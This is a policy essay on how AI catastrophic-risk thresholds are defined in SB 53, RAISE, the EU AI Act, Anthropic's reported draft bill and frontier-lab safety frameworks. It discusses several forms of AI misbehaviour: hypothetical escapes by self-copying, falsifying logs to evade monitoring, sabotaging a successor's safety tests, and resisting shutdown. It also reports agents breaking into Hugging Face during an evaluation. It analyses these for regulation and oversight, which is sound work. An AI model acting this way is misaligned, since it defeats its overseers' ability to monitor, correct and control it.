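The first condition concerns what might happen, so a risk can be catastrophic before anyone is hurt. SB 53 sets a precise threshold for harm, but it doesn't say how likely that harm must be for the risk to be "material". If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, but a developer could still argue that the chance was too small to be material.

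"Materially contribute" means the model doesn't have to be the only cause. If terrorists do most of the work on a weapon but use a model to get past the hardest step, the developer may still have contributed materially. The Act doesn't specify how much help is enough.

The Act's casualty threshold is more than 50 people, counting deaths and serious injuries together. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. If an AI system's error cut a company's market value by $10 billion and damaged nothing else, there would be no property loss under SB 53.

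The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up through unrelated events. A model that stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies would take $2 billion in total, but a court might treat this as a thousand small incidents.

The list of conduct leaves another gap because it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network would be supervising it, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition even if 200 patients died. The law therefore covers attacks that a model carries out by itself more fully than attacks in which a person uses it as a tool, unless the attack involves one of the listed weapons.

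Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). This works like a legal test of uplift. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military use. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

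### Does the listed conduct count without the casualties?

Summaries of SB 53 differ on how the list relates to the casualty figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives four alternatives: contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage, helping to create a weapon, committing crimes or cyberattacks without human intervention, and evading control. On that reading, a model that evaded its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone.

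The Act's definition requires both a listed kind of conduct by the model and a minimum level of casualties or damage. It covers deaths, injuries or damage "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and then lists three kinds of conduct. A developer therefore has to ask whether its model could do at least one of these things and whether more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could foreseeably result.

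If the conduct counted by itself, an AI office assistant that kept sending emails after its user told it to stop might be a catastrophic risk. Under the actual text, it is a malfunction unless it could lead to something much worse.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a separate definition for events that developers must report. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
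- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last item does not apply if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise, every test that elicited deception might be a reportable incident.

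These definitions have a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk. A single injury is enough if someone stole the weights or the developer lost control of the model, and deception can count even if it injures no one. The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

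The Act's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also covers property damage resulting from stolen or altered model weights. An employee may therefore be protected for reporting an incident that the company itself has no duty to report.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own published plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is a thousandth of the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. Compensation for the harm itself would have to come through other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force.

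### Three invented incidents

Suppose a model gives a group expert help in making a nerve agent, and the group releases it in a railway station, killing 40 people. This conduct is on the list and the deaths come from one incident, so whether the harm passes the threshold depends on how many others are seriously injured. If 11 are, the total is 51 casualties, which is over the threshold. An attack that kills 40 people would usually injure at least that many more, so it is more likely to pass the threshold than the death toll alone suggests.

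If nobody else is seriously hurt, the number of casualties is below the legal threshold, but the danger may still have been a catastrophic risk before the attack. A model that can help make a nerve agent could foreseeably contribute to an attack with hundreds of casualties, however many this one caused. The developer's published plan should have covered that risk.

It is less clear whether the developer must report the attack. On a strict reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialized when 40 people die. But the risk could also be read more broadly as the risk that someone would use the model to make a nerve agent, which did happen. Courts must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the broader reading.

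If ten linked attacks kill thirty people each, the total is 300 deaths, but no single attack reaches 51 deaths or serious injuries unless it also seriously injures at least 21 people. The outcome then depends on whether the ten attacks are a "single incident", which the Act doesn't define. If one group used the same weapon in ten stations on the same morning, a court could easily see one incident. If ten unconnected people got the same recipe from the model over a year, it would probably see ten. For cases in between, the instruction to construe the Act liberally favors adding the deaths together, but a developer's lawyers would have a serious argument against doing so.

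*An AI system that escapes control and harms nobody.* Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and runs there for two days before the developer shuts it down. Evading control is on the list, but the escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably have led to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That may well be true of a model capable of serious cyberattacks, but not of a weak one.

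Whether the developer must report the escape depends on how the model got out. No one was hurt, so only the item on deception can apply. If the model falsified its activity logs to hide the escape, and the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it. If the model simply found an unsecured connection and used it, the developer does not have to report it, even though the result is the same. This is a weakness in a law meant to give early warning, because authorities could learn from a harmless escape without anyone being hurt.

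During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage such an event "would not trigger anything". This is slightly overstated for SB 53, whose item on deception has no minimum number of casualties. But the objection holds for any break-in that involves no deception and injures nobody.

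### How the numbers moved

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The law professor Lessig (2024) explained in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that this covered the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused "mass casualties", which the bill did not quantify. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost more than $500 million, and mass casualties or damage above $500 million from models acting with limited human oversight. On his account, the infrastructure provision did not require the model to act alone, so SB 1047 would have applied to the criminal in the hospital example if the damage was large enough.

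Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a new approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then introduced SB 53. In July 2025, the new bill's threshold for catastrophic harm was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and by September it had been lowered to more than 50.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and set the threshold at 100 people. That version also had a stricter test of causation, which the Future of Privacy Forum described as requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York later aligned the law with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

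| Bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "mass casualties", no number | above $500 million |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | more than 100 | more than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE, after alignment with California | more than 50 | more than $1 billion |

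California ended up with a casualty threshold half as high as in July 2025, which broadens the law because more dangers qualify. Its damage threshold is twice as high as in SB 1047, which narrows the law.

The final version of SB 53 has a lower casualty threshold than earlier drafts, so it covers more dangers, but it places lighter duties on developers. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, but the signed Act does not. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis on the California Legislature's site.

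The findings at the start of SB 53 list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible dangers, but do not explain the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. From 2027, a state department must review some of the Act's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The casualty threshold will therefore stay the same unless someone proposes to change it.

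The most likely explanation is bargaining. According to thezvi, a commentator rather than a legislator, the thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. This account is consistent with how the figure changed: it halved in about two months, with no published calculation to support it.

The numbers have spread anyway. A discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Each new law that adopts California's numbers makes them look more like an established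 standard, although California's act contains no justification for choosing them.

### The European Union's definition has no death count

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

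It can therefore include dangers that California's leaves out. A model that gradually distorted elections in several countries might pose a systemic risk, even if nobody died and no property was lost. The human-directed attack on hospitals and the thousand separate thefts might also qualify. The third invented incident is easier to assess too, because a regulator could examine what the escape revealed about the model without first estimating casualties.

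Because "significant" is open to interpretation, two competent regulators could disagree about the same model, and a company might not know in advance which of them it would face. California's number makes one part of the question easy to check, but people still have to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and where one incident ends. The number is most useful after a disaster, when there are casualties to count, because before one a developer under either law has to forecast the harm.

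### Anthropic's draft federal bill

SB 53's casualty threshold determines what companies must plan for. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would use the same threshold for a more drastic measure, the power to stop a model. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to members of Congress, and Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

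CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill under which independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically examine a developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

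The bill uses California's numbers, but its other conditions are tighter. "Imminent" replaces "material", and the reported list of dangers is shorter than the one in SB 53, which also includes chemical and nuclear weapons and autonomous crimes such as theft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud would not qualify. Such fraud could qualify under SB 53 if the model acted without meaningful oversight and took more than $1 billion in one incident.

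The draft goes further than SB 53 on some points. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Developers would also have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. This requirement would cover many escapes that injure nobody, which SB 53 can miss.

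In early November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The others include the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that several critics consider stronger, and bills that would ban superintelligence outright.

### Does the line set an acceptable body count?

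Many reactions to the draft were about its threshold of 50 deaths. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the proposal of letting technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently weren't a problem. Mother Jones concluded that the government "would not be able to regulate" a model that might kill only a few people.

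Taken literally, the charge confuses a threshold for intervention with permission to do harm below it. Suppose a law let a health minister close a city's borders if an epidemic threatened more than 1,000 lives. Killing 999 people would still be illegal, because the ordinary rules on homicide and negligence would still cover even a single death. Cimino made this argument for the draft, saying that the threshold does not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools.

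The laws' two thresholds are separate ways for an event to be large enough, and applying them doesn't require converting between casualties and dollars. This is the answer to the charge that they put a price on life. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people does give an implied rate of $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, but neither law lets a developer pay that amount for a death. The earlier figure of 100 people would have given a rate of $10 million.

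This reply succeeds only if other powers still apply to harms below the threshold. Liability mostly works after the harm, by making a company pay. If a model were likely to kill 40 people next week, the right to sue later would be a poor substitute for switching it off. It therefore matters who could halt the model if the Commerce Department could not.

CNA reports that the draft explicitly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, read the text as also stopping states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Calvin is right, nobody could order a frontier model suspended before it does harm unless the threshold of 50 is met.

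Cimino's assurance that other tools would remain, including national security authorities and export controls, is hard to reconcile with those provisions. Tech Times UK likewise cautions that the government might keep other legal avenues. But the federal government has already acted without a casualty threshold, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A bill that routes every suspension through one department and one court would take away some of that freedom.

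Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, noted that a president could abuse an emergency power to shut down a company he disliked. That risk is a good reason to make the government persuade a judge, but a much weaker reason for a threshold of 50 deaths, because a judge can detect a baseless case about 10 deaths as well as one about 60.

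Cimino said that courts should be able to act quickly, as they can with urgent dangers at work. Under American workplace safety law, the government can ask a federal court to stop a practice that could be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, even if it endangers only one worker, such as someone in a collapsing trench. A federal AI law could adopt the same rule for imminent deaths and keep a higher threshold for duties that always apply to every large developer. Cimino has since conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

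The draft's casualty threshold of 50 poses little difficulty for someone trying to prevent extinction, because a model that threatened everyone alive would far exceed it. The obstacle would be proving that the danger is imminent, which a developer could dispute even while accepting that the threshold was met. Calvin adds that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected that the draft would make it even harder than it already is for a court to stop an AI that threatens all of humanity.

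## How do AI developers define the harms they guard against?

California's law lets each company choose its own capability thresholds, so company policies largely determine what staff test for and what happens when a model fails a test. OpenAI has two such policies, which set very different figures for how severe a harm must be to count.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets SB 53 and the European Union's rules. It defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

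### How far apart are OpenAI's two figures?

"Thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are not exact numbers. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000 people, the older figure is 40 to 100 times the newer one of 50. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $500 billion, the older figure is 200 to 500 times the newer one of $1 billion. The gap is therefore about five times wider for money than for people. A cyberattack that killed 600 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would far exceed both newer figures but would not count as severe harm under the older definition.

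OpenAI's documents and SB 53 also count different harms. A stock market crash might be economic damage under the Preparedness Framework but not property damage under SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework, which paraphrases the law, mentions only fatalities, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would therefore pass the law's threshold but not the framework's. OpenAI presents its figures as examples of what the framework covers, and the law applies to the company regardless, but an employee who relied on the paraphrase could wrongly conclude that such an attack falls below the legal threshold.

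OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. It acknowledges in the Frontier Governance Framework that its two policies may define catastrophic risk differently.

The roughly 100-fold gap between the two harm thresholds matters less in practice than it appears to, because the two documents share their most important capability thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework's top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" thresholds almost word for word, so lowering the harm threshold did not make the top capability thresholds any easier to reach.

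The newer document covers more kinds of danger. It includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which need not kill anyone. It also has a separate category for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of the tiers in that category exploratory.

### Which severe harms get the closest attention?

Under the Preparedness Framework, a danger has to meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it most closely:

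- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm
- testers can measure the relevant capability
- the harm would be severe
- the harm was not already possible, at that scale or cost or for that kind of attacker, with the tools of about 2021
- people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

Three areas met these conditions in the April 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several others on a second list for further research. They include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons.

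The second condition is a problem for anyone trying to prevent extinction, because an enormous danger can be left off the main list if nobody knows how to test for it. Gradual disempowerment would probably be left off for this reason, even though it is irreversible by definition. The second list still affects what OpenAI does. For example, if a model that has reached a high level in one of the three main areas also gains a new ability to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must hold up against that ability. But the second list has no High and Critical levels of its own, so being good at copying itself is not enough for a model to trigger a halt.

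The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or severe harm of many people, and stated that this included existential risk. The 2025 definition replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", changed "many" to "thousands" and left out existential risk.

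### Why does Anthropic refuse to give a number?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst things advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory figures, including those in SB 53, in separate documents.

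This definition sets a much higher threshold than California's. An attack that killed 60 people would not meet it, because the attack would not destabilize global systems. But since the definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, two people at Anthropic could disagree about whether a disaster that killed 100,000 people would qualify. The individual thresholds in the policy are more specific, and two of them describe an enormous harm without using a death count.

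**New biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic has one threshold for help with known weapons and another for help with novel ones. The second covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. That is 300,000 times California's figure of 50, but less than 0.2 percent of humanity. "Or worse" sets no upper limit, so a weapon that could kill everyone would also count.

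The threshold depends on how much a model helps. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place, so that the team can manage the whole process from design to release. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that the baseline does not rise each time a company releases a better model. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to track the threat more closely.

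Another threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This threshold treats the increased risk as a harm even if the sabotage hurts no one at the time.

Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety. Suppose a model that helps write safety tests quietly weakens the ones that would reveal deception in the next model, and the company then passes that model and gives it wide access. If the sabotage raises the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity from 1 percent to 3 percent, it adds about 16 million expected deaths. It would add almost none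 if an engineer found and repaired the weakened tests the next morning. This is why Anthropic says irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices.

Such sabotage counts as an existential risk factor if the later catastrophe could be existential. Of the thresholds described here, this one is closest to the concerns of people who aim to prevent extinction, and it would be hard to express in a rule based on casualties.

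When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans only to describe its models' capabilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that the industry go further, with each leading developer making a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, because it argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

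### When does AI research speed itself up too much?

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that AI could accelerate AI research until people can no longer keep up with the dangers. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplied a measure of capability by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

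OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a research agent better than any human scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If OpenAI and Anthropic measured from the same baseline, a threefold acceleration would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's stated response is stricter, however. It says it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic lists work it will do on security, monitoring and outside review.

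On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

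The distinction may affect what Anthropic has to do next, because its strictest commitments, including delays when it is clearly ahead of competitors, apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross this threshold. A forecast about the company's progress does not show which model has crossed it.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It doesn't set a number of deaths that counts as severe harm either. A model reaches the level for biological and chemical weapons if it would give people with modest resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected" harm takes probability into account, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not.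 The 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation.

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, started from specific outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Staff described how someone might bring about each outcome and assessed whether a model would help. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely made one of these scenarios possible, and would not release one that gave significant help without making the scenario possible. OpenAI says this framework informed its own five conditions. Starting from outcomes makes the purpose of each test clear, but the 2025 version included no outcome for loss of control, so a model whose only danger was loss of control would have passed.

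| Policy | Term for the harm | Figure | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | severe harm | thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | systemic risk | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | do not deploy until the remaining risk is acceptable |
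| Anthropic, version 3.4 | catastrophic risk | none | varies by threshold; delay in some situations that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | severe harm | none | review the case for safety before release |
| Meta, 2025 | catastrophic outcome | none | stop development |

### From harm to safeguard: the case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The case shows how a definition of harm leads to a product decision.

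1. OpenAI starts from severe harm, meaning thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It then describes how AI could cause such harm. In cybersecurity, a single person or group with a way into almost any software could attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.
3. From this it derives an ability that testers can look for. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.
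4. The ability triggers a safeguard. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI uses the casualty figure only in the first step. It applies the lower level, "High", to models that significantly increase existing dangers, and "Critical" to those that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. "High" therefore does not mean a smaller death toll than "Critical".

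OpenAI found in early August that Astra might be Critical and paused work on the model, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This fits the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it announced the model's release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

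OpenAI had begun work on safeguards weeks before the finding. From 7 August, 27 days before the release, it monitored all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20 percent to the computation needed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the other measures. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and restricted its strongest cyber tools, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

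The restrictions have a downside for safety as well as for sales. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and fix their own weaknesses. If attackers get similar tools elsewhere, those organizations will be less prepared. Reaching the Critical level therefore did not lead to a ban on the model, and OpenAI's framework did not require one.

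The fourth step is the weak point. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified Critical safeguards, but it did not describe them. It had to work them out when it already had a model that needed them and a commercial reason to release that model. The decision also stayed inside the company. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. An outsider could not have used the 2025 framework to check Astra's safeguards, though this does not show that they were inadequate.

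The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that developers can fail before they apply a threshold, by misjudging what a model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because the company had underestimated its capabilities. OpenAI later said publicly that, in its own retrospective tests, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is some reassurance about those products, but it also means the unreleased model had weaker protection than they did.

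### Have the companies updated their policies since?

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document, mostly written in 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The incident killed nobody and caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it helped change the policy before any severe harm had occurred.

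OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by 18 November 2026, but it has released parts of what might go into it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

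OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. Models in training no longer have live internet access. The company has also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These changes extend protection to the period before release, when a model might first escape its developer's control. They leave the 2025 definition of severe harm in place for now.

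Anthropic's version 3.4 also appears to be its latest. The company says it is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic also said it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

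### Does the word "catastrophic" hide extinction?

Some people who want to prevent extinction regard "catastrophic risk" as a euphemism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement, which named extinction, but the company's current definition of severe harm does not mention it. The statement's organizers wanted to make it easier to speak openly about the worst outcomes, and a company that moves to a milder term makes that a little harder again.

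The complaint is strongest against OpenAI's change of wording between 2023 and 2025. It is weaker against the rest of the framework, where OpenAI still discusses biological weapons that could kill millions and threats to human control of AI. It hardly applies to Anthropic, whose definition mentions existential threats.

The word "catastrophic" also causes misunderstandings, because it covers much smaller harms in California's law than in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic reported that a model posed a low catastrophic risk, it would not be claiming that the model was unlikely to contribute to an attack that killed 60 people. A company could also comply with a law on catastrophic risk without showing much about the risk of extinction.

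There are still good reasons to use a wider term than "extinction." The same ability can lead to harms of very different sizes, and testers often can't predict which. A model that finds unknown flaws in software might help a criminal shut down one hospital or help an army disable another country's defenses, and the safeguards against both are largely the same. A wider term also lets employees who doubt that AI could cause extinction apply the same rule as colleagues who fear it, and it covers permanent disempowerment, which "extinction" leaves out.

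None of this justifies leaving extinction off the list of possible results. A company can use the broad term and also name the worst outcomes, as Anthropic's definition does in a single sentence.

The choice of which dangers get their own thresholds matters more than the word used to describe them. Better filters against requests for help with weapons reduce catastrophic risk, but they do little to stop a model from sabotaging its successor's safety tests. A company that reports on both under one heading can show steady progress while the second problem gets worse. OpenAI could restore the mention of existential risk in its rewritten framework with a single clause. Moving self-copying models and models that undermine their safeguards onto its main list would change more, because its staff would then have to set thresholds for those abilities and decide what to do when a model reached them.

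## How likely are AI catastrophes of different sizes?

Neither California's law nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a probability on the harms it covers, and nobody can calculate one from past events the way an insurer can for house fires. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but that is weak evidence of safety because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If each year carried the same independent chance of a catastrophe, four years without one would rule out only chances above about 53 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The chance of human extinction can never be estimated from past cases, because nobody would be left to record the first one.

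Counting smaller disasters is not a reliable way to estimate how likely larger ones are. Someone who counted deaths in ordinary influenza seasons before 1918 would not have predicted that year's pandemic. Estimates for AI catastrophes therefore rely on judgment, experiments that test one part of a possible disaster, and analysis of what could physically kill everyone.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

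The smallest harm with a recent forecast is similar to the one in California's law. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

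In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters saw a 50 percent chance of it coming by 2035. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 31 percent by 2035 for the experts and 35 percent for the superforecasters.

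Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. Many such events would not meet California's definition, which requires a frontier model to do one of a few listed things. The forecast is still useful to a legislature because it can be checked fairly soon. Both groups put a quarter of the probability before 2031, and superforecasters have proved their skill over periods nearly that long.

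### An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if a large language model (LLM) could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent. Over ten years, these annual rates amount to chances of about 3, 14 and 4 percent.

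OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached that level, which most of the experts had not expected until after 2030. By the experts' own estimates, the higher risk applied from then on unless the safeguards were in place.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models that pass written tests also help people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet.

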